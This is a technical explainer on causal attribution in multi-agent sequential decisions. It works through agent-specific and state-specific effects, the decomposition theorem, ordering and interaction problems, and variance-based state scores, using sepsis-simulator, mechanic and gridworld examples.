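To connect the two ideas, Triantafyllou and colleagues define a fixed path-specific effect, which gives each arrow three possible settings instead of two. The definition uses two non-overlapping sets of arrows, an effect set $g$ and a reference set $g^*$, and keeps the action itself at its reference value $x^*$.

| Arrow | Value it passes on |
|---|---|
| in $g$ | what its source would have been under $x$ |
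| in $g^*$ | what its source would have been under $x^*$ |
| in neither set | what its source is in the altered model |

If $M_q$ is the model with these settings, the fixed path-specific effect is

$$\mathrm{FPSE}^{g,g^*}_{x,x^*}(Y) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}]_{M_q} - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}]_M.$$

To get an agent-specific effect, we put all arrows that leave the effect agents' later actions into $g$ and those that leave the other agents' later actions into $g^*$. In the sepsis case, the arrows from the clinician's responses go into $g$ and those from the AI's second recommendation go into $g^*$. The arrow from one patient condition to the next is in neither set, so the patient's condition develops from whatever treatment they get in the mixed world.

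The proof that the two effects are equal goes through the run one state at a time. The state immediately after the changed action is the same in both constructions because no later action has affected it. If a state is the same in both, the next one is too, because the same equation determines it from the same state, inserted actions and noise.

Ordinary path-specific effects are also a special case. If $\bar g$ is the set of all arrows outside $g$, then

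$$\mathrm{PSE}^{g}_{x,x^*}(Y) \;=\; \mathrm{FPSE}^{\bar g,\,\emptyset}_{x^*,x}(Y) + \mathrm{TE}_{x,x^*}(Y).$$

The reference set is empty here, and $x$ and $x^*$ are swapped. For the patient who died after two rounds of C, the natural direct effect (0.286) equals the total effect (0.543) plus a fixed path-specific effect (−0.257). This path-specific effect is the natural indirect effect of the reverse change.

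### Two clinicians compared

Path-specific effects are wrong for a clinician who looks only at the patient's condition and for one who never overrides the AI. We can see the size of each error in the invented ward.

The treatments work as before, but the AI now recommends E when two vital signs are out of range and C otherwise. A watchful clinician ignores the recommendation. They leave the AI in charge while the patient is stable, but take over and give C as soon as two vital signs are out of range. A deferential clinician accepts every recommendation.

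Each clinician has a patient who starts with one vital sign out of range, receives C and gets worse. The AI then recommends E. The watchful clinician gives C instead, the deferential clinician accepts E, and both patients die. What would have happened if the AI had recommended E in the first round?

As before, E would have worked in the first round with probability 0.286, given that C failed. A patient whom E helped could not have died in the remaining round. If E had failed, the second round would have gone as it did in the record. The total effect is therefore 0.286 for both patients. The next table shows the clinician's part by each measure. Both path-specific effects keep the AI's second recommendation as recorded. They differ in whether the arrow from the first recommendation to the patient's next condition is off or on.

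| Clinician | Path-specific, arrow off | Path-specific, arrow on | Agent-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchful | 0 | 0.286 | 0.082 |
| Deferential | 0 | 0.286 | 0 |

Neither path-specific effect distinguishes the watchful clinician from the deferential one. The watchful clinician has nothing new to react to when the arrow is off, and even the deferential clinician gets credit for all the benefit of E when it is on.

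The agent-specific effect is zero for the deferential clinician, who accepts every recommendation in all three worlds. In the changed world, E works with probability 0.286, and if it does, the watchful clinician has no reason to take over in the second round. In the mixed world, C has failed and the AI recommends E in the second round, as in the record. If the clinician doesn't take over, the patient receives E, which works with probability 0.286 because C also failed in the recorded second round. The effect for the watchful clinician is therefore 0.286 × 0.286 = 0.082. It is positive because taking over replaced the AI's E with a worse treatment.

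In this mixed world, the patient is in critical condition, but the clinician does not intervene because the same patient is well in another world. The number measures how much the clinician's reaction mattered to the outcome. It does not predict what a real clinician would do in that situation.

In the watchful clinician's case, the effect falls from 0.082 to zero if the AI is also an effect agent. When E works in the changed world, the AI goes back to recommending C in the second round, and C would have failed again in the mixed world. A group's responses can therefore carry a smaller effect than one member's responses alone.

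### The 2024 sepsis experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared agent-specific and path-specific effects in the sepsis simulator. At each level of trust in the AI, they generated 100 runs that ended in failure. They estimated the total counterfactual effect of every alternative action that either agent could have taken, using 100 samples of the noise. They kept the 9,197 actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. They then computed the clinician-specific effect of each AI action they had kept and the AI-specific effect of each clinician action.

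When a patient died before the twentieth round, the outcome was the patient's state at the moment of death. A total effect of 0.8 in such a run means that the patient would have had an 80% chance of not dying at that moment, but could still have died a round later.

The AI's policy and the clinician's policy led to similar numbers of bad outcomes when each was used alone, although the clinician's patients tended to leave hospital earlier. The experiment is therefore not a case of a competent clinician correcting a bad AI.

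The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. The AI-specific effect rose with trust because the AI's later recommendations reached the patient more often. For comparison, Triantafyllou and colleagues used the path-specific effect with the arrow on. It showed a weaker trend for the clinician and stayed positive at full trust, when the clinician made no decisions. It had the same fault for the AI, assigning a positive effect to its responses when trust was zero.

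The zero at full trust follows from the definition, because a clinician who always accepts takes the same action in all three worlds. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the path-specific measure goes wrong in ordinary simulated runs as well as in examples designed to make it fail.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that agent-specific effects could reveal how much a clinician trusts the AI. This seems indirect, since computing the effect already requires a model of the clinician's policy, and anyone with the records can count how often the clinician overrides the AI. The effect is more useful for showing how much the overrides change the patient's outcome. A clinician may override often but choose treatments that work equally well, or override rarely but at moments when the choice decides whether the patient lives.

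The simulation is also a weak test of how clinicians respond to AI, because a single trust parameter governs overrides in all states. The physicians tested by Festor and colleagues stopped unsafe recommendations far more often than safe ones. If clinicians override selectively in this way, the same overall override rate could produce a very different clinician-specific effect.

In a later experiment with 600 failed runs, Triantafyllou and colleagues used scores derived from agent-specific effects and again found that the clinician's score fell as trust rose, reaching zero at full trust. The experiment used the same kind of simulated clinician, so it is better evidence that the method gives consistent results than that it works in real hospitals.

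In the 2024 experiment, at a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the selected AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, the clinician's changed responses would probably have prevented the recorded failure even if the AI had repeated all its original recommendations. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that the effect of an action is often attributable to the behaviour of other agents.

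Like a natural indirect effect, a clinician-specific effect can include cases in which the AI's changed action would also have saved the patient, so a value above 0.75 doesn't mean that the AI's recommendation itself made little difference. To find out how much difference it made, we also need to know what would have been lost if the clinician had responded the same way but the AI's changed action had never directly benefited the patient.

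## Splitting the total effect between agents and environment

For the patient who died after two rounds of C, the clinician's changed responses account for 0.429 of the total effect of 0.543. The other 0.114 is what the patient would lose if the clinician still responded as if to E but the AI's recommendation went back to C. In a theorem published in 2025, Triantafyllou and colleagues extend this subtraction to any number of agents and steps. The theorem divides an action's total counterfactual effect into the part that comes through the agents' changed choices and the part that would come through the environment even if no agent reacted.

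### The agents' part and the environment's part

The agents' part is the total agent-specific effect, which keeps the recorded action but inserts the changed responses of every agent:

$$\mathrm{ASE}^{\{1,\dots,n\}}_{a_{i,t},\,\tau(A_{i,t})}(Y \mid \tau) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \tau; M\,]_{M^{do(I)}} - \tau(Y), \qquad I = \{A_{j,t'} := A_{j,t'[a_{i,t}]}\}_{\text{all } j,\; t'>t}.$$

This includes later choices by the agent whose action we change.

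The state-specific effect does the opposite. We change the action at step $t$ and make all agents repeat their recorded actions from then on:

$$\mathrm{SSE}_{a_{i,t},\,\tau(A_{i,t})}(Y \mid \tau) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{a_{i,t}} \mid \tau; M\,]_{M^{do(J)}} - \tau(Y), \qquad J = \{A_{j,t'} := \tau(A_{j,t'})\}_{\text{all } j,\; t'>t}.$$

This is Pearl's natural direct effect for a single run, with the list of all later actions as the mediator.

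Both effects involve changes in state, since agents can affect the outcome only by acting on the environment. A changed state leads agents to choose differently, and it also affects how the environment evolves even if their choices stay the same. The total agent-specific effect isolates the consequences of the new choices, and the state-specific effect isolates the rest.

The theorem uses the state-specific effect of the reverse change, from $a_{i,t}$ back to the recorded action. We start in the world where the action was different and everyone responded to it. We then undo the action but keep the responses:

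$$\mathrm{SSE}_{\tau(A_{i,t}),\,a_{i,t}}(Y \mid \tau) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \tau; M\,]_{M^{do(I)}} - \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{a_{i,t}} \mid \tau\,]_M.$$

Triantafyllou and colleagues call this the reverse state-specific effect. For the patient who died, it is 0.429 − 0.543 = −0.114. It is negative because taking E back would have lowered the chance of survival, so the environment's part of the benefit is +0.114.

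### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that the total counterfactual effect (TCFE) equals the total agent-specific effect minus the reverse state-specific effect. To prove it, we add and subtract the outcome in the mixed world, where the recorded action meets the changed responses:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{TCFE} &= \mathbb{E}[Y_{a_{i,t}} \mid \tau]_M - \tau(Y) \\
&= \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \tau; M]_{M^{do(I)}} - \tau(Y)\big)}_{\text{total agent-specific effect}} - \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \tau; M]_{M^{do(I)}} - \mathbb{E}[Y_{a_{i,t}} \mid \tau]_M\big)}_{\text{reverse state-specific effect}}.
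\end{aligned}$$

Triantafyllou and colleagues present the result as an extension of Pearl's formula for natural effects. It follows from the definitions by algebra. Because the term for the mixed world cancels out, the result holds for every model and for each individual setting of the noise. The assumptions about noise matter when we compute the two parts from data.

The parts would add up to the total effect with any other world in place of the mixed one, so this is no evidence that they are the right parts.

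### Four losses

An invented case with one later agent and no randomness shows the difficulty. A purchasing agent decides not to order a spare part for a machine. A mechanic finds no part in stock and patches the machine, which breaks down and costs the firm $10,000. If the part had been in stock, the mechanic would have opened the machine and replaced the worn part, and the firm would have lost nothing.

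The example has two more worlds. In one, the part is in stock but the mechanic patches the machine anyway. The machine still breaks down, but the part shortens the repair, and the loss is 8. In the other, there is no part but the mechanic opens the machine as if there were. Cleaning it delays the breakdown a little, and the loss is 9.

| Spare part | Mechanic | What has changed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
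| not ordered | patches | nothing | 10 |
| not ordered | opens the machine | only the later agent's action | 9 |
| ordered | patches | only the state | 8 |
| ordered | opens the machine | both | 0 |

The outcome is a loss, so negative effects are improvements. The total effect of ordering the part is 0 − 10 = −10. The total agent-specific effect is 9 − 10 = −1, and the state-specific effect is 8 − 10 = −2. The reverse state-specific effect is 9 − 0 = +9, because taking the part away from a mechanic who has opened the machine raises the loss from 0 to 9. By the theorem, the total effect is therefore −1 − 9 = −10, which attributes 1 point of the 10-point reduction in loss to the agents and 9 to the environment.

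The agents' part and the ordinary state-specific effect add up to only −3. The missing −7 is the interaction, meaning the part of the effect that occurs only if the state and the mechanic's action change together:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{TCFE} - \mathrm{ASE}^{\{1,\dots,n\}} - \mathrm{SSE} = 0 - 9 - 8 + 10 = -7.$$

Statisticians call this a mediated interaction, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula for a general exposure and mediator. The theorem includes the whole interaction in the environment's part, so that part is 9 rather than 2.

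### The other order

Triantafyllou and colleagues state their theorem in only one order. The alternative order and the comparison between the two are an analysis of their definitions, not a finding of their paper.

Instead of the world in which only the mechanic's action changes, we can add and subtract the world in which only the state changes. Define the reverse agent effect as the change in the outcome if we start in the changed world, keep the changed action, and return all later actions to their recorded values:

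$$\mathrm{rASE} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{a_{i,t}} \mid \tau; M\,]_{M^{do(J)}} - \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{a_{i,t}} \mid \tau\,]_M, \qquad \mathrm{TCFE} = \mathrm{SSE} - \mathrm{rASE}.$$

In the example, the reverse agent effect is 8 − 0 = +8, so the total effect is −2 − 8 = −10. This split is as exact as the theorem's, but the agents now account for 8 of the 10 and the environment for 2.

The two splits differ only in where they include the interaction. Counting the agents first puts it in the environment's part, and counting the state first puts it in the agents' part. The order makes no difference if the average interaction is zero.

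The interaction can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone, so both natural effects are zero. As a result, one order of decomposition assigns the entire benefit to the direct route, and the other assigns it to the proteins.

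Counting a factor first shrinks its share when the two factors are complements and enlarges it when they are substitutes. The part and the mechanic's work are complements, since each is worth little without the other. For the patient who died, E and the clinician's override were substitutes, because some patients would have survived with either. The interaction is 0.543 − 0.286 − 0.429 = −0.171, which reduces the total effect. The clinician's share is 0.429 when we count the clinician first and 0.257 when we count E first.

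### What could justify an order

We can choose whether to count the direct or the mediated effect first based on the question we want to answer. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) recommends starting with the effect we take for granted if we want to know whether the other one also exists. If we have no such question, we should report the results of both orders.

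The theorem counts the agents' effect first. This suits an investigator who knows that the other agents reacted and wants to know whether the action also had an effect of its own. This order is unusual in mediation analysis. According to *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, methodological papers present either both orders or only the one that counts the direct effect first. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), on survey experiments that vary several attributes of the options at once, follows the usual practice and includes the mediated interaction in the indirect effect. By that convention, the mechanic's response would account for 8 of the 10.

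The orders also measure the two parts by different standards. The mechanic's −1 is what the changed response would have achieved alone, and the −8 is what the firm would have lost without it. The theorem measures the agents' part by what they could have achieved alone, but the environment's part by what would have been lost without it. The −1 helps show whether the mechanic's response was enough to prevent the loss, and the −8 whether it was needed. *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation* (2024) uses separate measures for a similar pair of questions, namely whether a treatment would still have been necessary and sufficient for an outcome if it had no influence through the mediator, and whether it would have been if it had influence only through the mediator.

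The order of events in time doesn't settle which effect to count first. The part arrives before the mechanic reacts to it, which would favour counting the state first, the opposite of the theorem's order. But in a longer run, state changes and responses alternate, so neither the agents' effect nor the environment's effect comes first as a whole. Even with a single response, it isn't obvious that the earlier event should get the smaller share of a joint effect.

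A better reason to prefer an order is that someone could bring about only one of the two intermediate worlds. The firm could produce the loss of 8 by ordering the part and forbidding the mechanic to open the machine. To produce the loss of 9, it would have to make the mechanic believe in a part that isn't there. A manager deciding whether to let the mechanic respond to new stock should therefore count the state first, because the reverse agent effect of 8 measures the value of that freedom once the part has arrived. If the mechanic's only alternative to patching were to fit the new part, the world without the part would make no sense, because he would have nothing to fit. Only one order would then remain, as in Opacic's study of high school and college.

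### Averaging, or reporting the interaction

If we have no reason to prefer either order, we can average their results. This gives the agents 4.5 and the environment 5.5, with each getting half of the interaction. The average treats both sides alike and still adds up to the total. It is the two-player Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Triantafyllou and colleagues later use to divide the agents' part among individual agents. But no single change to the mechanic's behaviour would alter the loss by 4.5, so this number is harder to act on than the 1 or the 8.

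| | Agents first (the theorem) | State first | Average | Interaction separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | −1 | −8 | −4.5 | −1 |
| Environment | −9 | −2 | −5.5 | −2 |
| Interaction | with the environment | with the agents | half to each | −7 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

We could also report the interaction separately. It occurs only because the mechanic responded, which is a reason to include it in the agents' share of the effect, but it also occurs only because the part was there. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that researchers too often treat such terms as a nuisance. One of their examples is acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. The inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux persists, and the effect is a mediated interaction.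 High radiation exposure can cause infertility by permanently damaging the gonads. That damage remains after the exposure ends, so the effect is pure mediation. Removing the cause after the damage has begun therefore helps in the first disease but not in the second.

An interaction of −7 means the firm should plan purchasing and repairs together. The firm could not learn this from either the 1 or the 9 in the theorem's split.

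Some mediation studies divide the total effect into four components, adding a second interaction term that depends on a freely chosen reference level of the mediator. For a recorded run, a natural reference level is the later actions that the agents actually took. The extra term is then zero, which leaves only the three numbers in the last column of the table.

Leaving out the interaction is worse than any of these options. The agents' −1 is a third of −3, but reporting that the agents carried a third of the effect would be misleading, since the calculation omits 7 of the 10. Daniel and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work that expressed path-specific effects as proportions of their own sum, which generally differs from the total effect.

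Reporting the interaction takes little extra effort in a simulator. The theorem already requires the recorded, changed and mixed worlds, and the interaction requires one more, in which only the action at step $t$ changes. With data from a sample of cases, researchers also have to test whether an apparent interaction is real, and *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) describes an approach for this. Large interactions of opposite sign can average to zero, for example if two treatments are complements for half of the patients and substitutes for the other half.

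### A sepsis run

Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the theorem to the simulated sepsis run in which switching the clinician's action from ventilation to vasopressors at step 10 has a total effect of 0.82. In the recorded run, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of ventilation, so the switch would override it.

The total agent-specific effect is about 0.374, or 45.6% of the total effect. This is the probability that treatment would have succeeded if the patient had received ventilation at step 10 as recorded, but the AI and the clinician had then acted as they would have after vasopressors. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, is the negative of the reverse state-specific effect. This is how much the probability of success falls if we take the vasopressors away without changing what the AI and the clinician do afterwards.

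Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute this 0.446 to the action's influence on the patient's state. As in the mechanic example, the figure includes any interaction, so it can differ from what the vasopressors would have achieved if all later treatments had stayed as recorded. We can't tell from the published split how large that effect was. If it was also 0.446, there is no interaction and the order doesn't matter. If it was only 0.1, counting the state first would raise the agents' share from 0.374 to 0.72.

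A sizeable interaction would be unsurprising because the AI and the clinician choose treatments to fit the patient's condition. In the mixed world, a patient who received ventilation gets the later treatments meant for one who received vasopressors. In the state-only world, a patient whom vasopressors helped keeps getting the treatments from a run that ended in failure. Both mismatches can grow as the run goes on.

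### A planner and two actors

Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested the split in a gridworld, a simulated environment made of square cells. Two actors collect objects from boxes and carry them to delivery locations. Delivering an object to the location of its own colour earns 180 points for pink, 150 for green and 90 for yellow. On the way, the actors may have to cross coloured cells that impose random penalties, which are much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the same colour. The penalty for crossing a green cell averages 40 points, but only 10 for an actor carrying a green object.

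A Llama language model acts as the planner. It sends the actors instructions on which box to examine, which object to pick up and where to take it. The actors are neural networks that Triantafyllou and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to follow such instructions. A component called the reporter sends the planner a description of what is in the boxes and what the actors have picked up.

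In the recorded run, both actors deliver pink objects and the total reward is 183.2 points. Triantafyllou and colleagues forced the second actor to disobey the planner and pick up a green object. The planner reacts by sending the second actor to the green location, while the first actor carries on as before. In one sampled counterfactual run, the total reward rises to 199 points. The second actor earns 30 points less for its delivery, but its penalties are 45 points lower, and the shorter run adds 0.8 points.

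Triantafyllou and colleagues computed the agents' part by letting the second actor take its new route while imposing the penalties it would have incurred with a pink object. For the state-specific effect, they had the actors repeat their recorded moves, with penalties as if the second actor were carrying the green object. These two effects did not add up to the total, which shows that interactions arise in simulations as well as in constructed examples. The theorem's two parts did add up to the total, as the theorem guarantees. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe this as an empirical validation, but it can only confirm that they computed the effects correctly.

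The published rewards show why the interaction matters here. With a pink object, the second actor would lose at least 30 points in each of the four green cells on its new route, compared with 25 in each of four coloured cells on the recorded route. It would also earn at most 150 points for the delivery instead of 180. Before discounting, the new route alone would have made the result at least 49 points worse, even though the new route and the green object together improved it in the sampled run. Because the agents' part is negative and the environment's part is positive, reporting them as percentages of the total, as in the sepsis run, would make no sense.

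In a second experiment, Triantafyllou and colleagues changed the planner's instruction instead of the actor's pickup. The planner tells the second actor to pick up the green object, and the actor obeys. From then on, the run is the same as in the first experiment, and so is the total effect. But the state-specific effect and its reverse are both zero, and the whole effect is attributed to the agents.

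An instruction affects the boxes or the grid only when an actor carries it out. Changing the instruction would therefore have made no difference if the actors' actions had been held fixed, either as recorded or as they would have been under the new instruction. The interaction is zero, so both orders give the same split.

The consequences of picking up the green object are counted differently in the two experiments. If we change the pickup itself, its physical consequences belong to the environment's part, but if we change the instruction, the pickup is a response and its consequences belong to the agents' part. So a larger environment share for the actor than for the planner doesn't mean that the actor's choice mattered more to the reward.

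The split also depends on which components we model as agents. If the second actor were a machine that always obeyed, we might treat it as part of the environment. Every movement and reward in the run would stay the same, but the consequences of its pickup would move to the environment's part, and the agents' part would include only the planner's later instruction to go to the green location.

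## Dividing the environment's share among state transitions

In the sepsis run in which the clinician could have switched to vasopressors at step 10, the environment's part of the effect is 0.446. An investigator may want to know when in the patient's course that part arose, but blocking one state at a time does not show this. The reverse state-specific effect holds all later actions fixed, so the action at step 10 can affect the outcome only through a single chain of patient states, each of which depends on the one before. Blocking any state in the chain removes the whole effect, so this test would attribute the whole effect to each state.

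Triantafyllou and colleagues use a different principle to divide the effect. They ask how much of our uncertainty about the effect would disappear if we knew what chance contributed at each step.

### Crediting a variable only for its own noise

The principle comes from *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024), which credits a variable only with what it adds to what it inherits from its causes. PyWhy's software guide to the method, *Quantifying Intrinsic Causal Influence*, explains it with three trains. Train C waits for train B, which waits for train A. Suppose the delays add up, and the delays that begin with A, B and C have variances of 90, 9 and 1. B's arrival time predicts C's departure almost perfectly, but most of B's delay comes from A. The intrinsic contributions to C's delay are therefore 90% for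 A, 9% for B and 1% for C itself.

To define the measure in general, we substitute each structural equation into the next until the target $Y$ is a function of noise terms alone. Suppose we already know a set $T$ of these terms. The intrinsic causal contribution of $X_j$ is the further drop in the expected variance of $Y$ when we also learn the noise of $X_j$:

$$\mathrm{ICC}(X_j \to Y \mid T) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid U_T)] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid U_T, U_j)].$$

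Janzing and colleagues also give a version that measures uncertainty by entropy instead of variance.

A variable that only copies its cause gets a contribution of zero, because it adds no variation of its own. Suppose C's dispatcher reads B's delay off a screen that always displays it correctly. Once we know the delays of A and B, we learn nothing more from the screen. The screen causally influences C even though its contribution is zero, because someone who tampered with it could make C leave early.

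Janzing and colleagues give this a causal meaning through what they call structure-preserving interventions, even though we only imagine learning the noise and don't change anything. A structure-preserving intervention controls only the delay that B adds, so B still waits for A as usual. A hard intervention that makes B arrive ten minutes late would instead stop B's delay from depending on A's. If the railway drew B's added delay at random from its usual distribution, the joint distribution of all the delays would stay the same, so nobody could detect the intervention from the timetable records. Because the noise terms are independent and nothing in the model causes them, $Y$ has the same distribution whether we learn that a noise term has a certain value or set it to that value.

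The contributions can depend on the order in which we learn the noise terms. Order makes no difference for the trains because the delays add up. Janzing and colleagues show that their method reduces to a simple analysis of variance in such linear cases. When noise terms interact, Janzing and colleagues use the Shapley value to average the contributions over all orders. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) connects the contributions to Sobol' indices, which engineers use to divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs.

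### From noise terms to state scores

In the version for agents, the target is the difference between two counterfactual outcomes. For every setting of the noise, Triantafyllou and colleagues compute

$$\Delta Y = Y_I - Y_{a_{i,t}}.$$

Here $Y_I$ is the outcome in the mixed world and $Y_{a_{i,t}}$ is the outcome in the changed world. The reverse state-specific effect (r-SSE) is the average of $\Delta Y$ over the noise values consistent with the run.

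They then group the noise terms by time step. The group for step $k$, written $\mathbf{U}^{S_k}$, contains the noise of the state $S_k$ and the noise of every action that agents take in that state. Going through the steps in order, they measure how much the expected variance of $\Delta Y$ falls when they add each group to those before it, $\mathbf{U}^{<S_k}$:

$$\mathrm{ICC}(S_k) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\Delta Y \mid \tau, \mathbf{U}^{<S_k}) \mid \tau] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\Delta Y \mid \tau, \mathbf{U}^{<S_k}, \mathbf{U}^{S_k}) \mid \tau].$$

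The score of a state is its share of the variance multiplied by the effect:

$$\psi_{S_k} = \frac{\mathrm{ICC}(S_k)}{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta Y \mid \tau)} \cdot \text{r-SSE}.$$

The case of the patient who died after two rounds of C is small enough to work through by hand if we treat the AI's turn and the clinician's turn as separate steps. Undoing the AI's recommendation of E changes the outcome only if the clinician would have accepted E and E would have worked. This has probability 0.114 and gives $\Delta Y = -1$. Otherwise $\Delta Y = 0$, so the variance of $\Delta Y$ is 0.114 × 0.886 = 0.101.

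Suppose we learn the clinician's noise first. If the clinician overrides E, $\Delta Y$ is zero. If the clinician accepts, $\Delta Y$ is −1 with probability 0.286, so its variance is 0.204. Since the clinician accepts with probability 0.4, the expected variance is now 0.082. Once we also learn whether the first treatment works, no uncertainty remains.

| What we learn | Variance left | Share of variance | Score |
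|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.101 | | |
| clinician's first response | 0.082 | 19% | −0.022 |
| whether the first treatment works | 0 | 81% | −0.092 |
| everything in the second round | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The scores add up to −0.114, the reverse state-specific effect for this patient. The −0.022 score formally belongs to the state in which the clinician has seen the recommendation but not yet acted. The only noise at that step is the clinician's own, so about a fifth of the effect we attributed to the environment comes from the clinician's unpredictability rather than chance in the environment. To avoid this, we could learn the state noise and the action noise separately and report two scores for each step.

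### Why the scores add up

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the scores of the states after the changed action sum to the reverse state-specific effect if the variance of $\Delta Y$ is positive. Each step begins with the variance left by the previous step, so when we add up the reductions in variance, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the variance at the start minus the variance at the end.

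At the start, the remaining variance is the whole variance of $\Delta Y$. Everything before the changed action happened as recorded in both worlds, so learning more about the noise behind it would not help us predict how the outcomes differ. At the end, the remaining variance is zero, because the full set of noise terms fixes both outcomes and hence their difference. The shares of variance therefore sum to one.

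In a deterministic world there is no variance to divide, so the method gives every state a score of zero. In the example of the mechanic and the spare part, nothing is random, so every state scores zero even though the reverse state-specific effect is 9. If the cost of the breakdown varied by even a few dollars, the state in which the machine breaks down would get the entire 9. A little noise can therefore raise a state's score from zero to the full effect while barely changing the average losses.

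### Time order and interactions

States follow one another in time, so Triantafyllou and colleagues see no need to average over orders. Janzing and colleagues also think it reasonable to skip the averaging when time gives the variables a unique order.

For the patient in the table, the clinician's share of the variance is 19% if we learn how the clinician would respond before we learn whether E would have worked. Reversing the order makes it 68%, and averaging the two orders makes it 44%. Only the first order matches the sequence of events, since the clinician responds before the treatment has any effect.

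Dividing the variance in time order gives a definite result, but it favours later events. Some of the variance comes from the interaction between two chance events, and all of that part is assigned to the later event because we can't remove it until we know both. In the table, the clinician accepting E and E working each matter only if the other happens, but their interaction is assigned entirely to the treatment. An early decision that makes a later lucky outcome possible can therefore get a low score.

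*Graph-based causal variance decompositions* (2026) shows that following the causal order also lets us compute the sequential contributions to an ordinary outcome's variance from observed variables instead of noise terms. In the train example, the recorded delays of A and B are as useful for predicting C as the noise behind them. State scores lack this advantage because $\Delta Y$ is the difference between two outcomes that never occur together. Its variance depends on how the noise links them, which we cannot determine from records alone.

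### A share of the variance is not a share of the effect

An invented case with two transitions shows how far a transition's score can be from its average contribution. The outcome is a total number of points. Undoing an action lowers the total by either 8 or 10 points at the first transition, and either raises it by 2 or lowers it by 4 at the second. The two possibilities at each transition are equally likely, and the transitions are independent.

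| Transition | Possible changes | Average change | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −8 or −10 | −9 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | +2 or −4 | −1 | 9 | −9 |

The reverse state-specific effect is −10 and the total variance is 10. The method therefore gives the first transition a tenth of the effect (−1) and the second nine tenths (−9), whereas their average contributions are −9 and −1. Both columns sum to −10, so we cannot use the theorem about the sum to choose between them.

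The signs of the scores can also be wrong. Shares of variance are never negative, so all scores have the same sign as the total. Suppose one transition lowers the result by 15 points on average, another raises it by 5, and the two have the same variance. Both get a score of −5, although the second raises the result.

Learning about the noise at a step can raise or lower our estimate of the effect, but these revisions average to zero at every step, so they can't be used to divide the average effect directly. Only their size differs between steps. The method measures this size by variance and divides the average effect in proportion to it, although the definition of the effect does not require the average and the variance to divide in the same proportions.

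Triantafyllou and colleagues interpret a score as the relative gain in precision from knowing what the state would have been at that step. This is correct, and Janzing and colleagues likewise point out that their measure concerns uncertainty about the target, not the effect on its expected value. But expressing the gain in units of the outcome can mislead, because a score of −9 points reads as though the state had lowered the outcome by 9 points.

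If the outcome is a total collected along the way, we can report the average difference at each step instead, which gives −9 and −1 in the example. This doesn't work for an outcome such as survival at the end of a run, where every state in the chain passes on the whole effect. In that case, we can still report the shares of variance as percentages of the uncertainty, which show the steps at which chance determines how large the effect is.

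### Four penalty cells

We can compare the two kinds of shares in the gridworld experiment because its outcome is the total reward. Undoing the second actor's pickup of the green object doesn't change that actor's route through four green cells, but it raises the average penalty in each cell by 30 points.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found that exactly four states have nonzero scores, at the steps when the actor crosses these cells. This is expected, since the penalties are the only random events in the environment. But the scores fall from each cell to the next, even though the average penalty is the same in all four.

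The cells differ in how much their penalties vary. Each has a low, a middle and a high penalty, and the low and high ones are more likely in some cells than in others. If the same noise produces the low, middle or high penalty in both worlds, undoing the pickup costs 25, 30 or 35 points. The published reward table then implies the following shares, without discounting:

| Column of the green cell | Probability of 25 / 30 / 35 | Average cost | Variance | Share of variance |
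|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.30 | 30 | 15 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 30 | 12.5 | 28% |
| 6 | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 30 | 10 | 22% |
| 7 | 0.15 / 0.70 / 0.15 | 30 | 7.5 | 17% |

Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute the falling scores to greater uncertainty about the penalties at earlier steps, and cite this reward table as confirmation. The explanation works if the actor crosses column 4 first. However, the boxes are on the right of the grid, and the actor moves left through the green cells. If the column numbers start from the left, as they usually do, the actor crosses column 7 first and the variances in the table rise along its route.

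Discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards, is unlikely to account for the difference. The actors were trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which would shrink the variance of a penalty by only about 2% per step. The factor would have to be below about 0.87 to make the scores fall all along a route from column 7 to column 4. A 2024 version of *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* reports the same fall and describes the effects as computed on the total collected reward, without mentioning a discount. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the scores that Triantafyllou and colleagues computed directly from the true model lie within the standard errors of their estimates.

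The recorded run might explain the fall. The reward table describes the penalties before anyone has seen a run, but the scores depend on the noise that remains uncertain afterwards. In the recorded run, the second actor lost 25 points in a coloured cell at each of steps 12, 13 and 14, an extreme penalty for such a cell. In the changed world, it crosses the last three green cells at those same steps. If one noise term sets the actor's penalty at each step whichever cell it enters, the record rules out two thirds of the possible noise values at these three steps. The variances along the leftward route would then fall from 7.5 to 6, 4.7 and finally 2.3.

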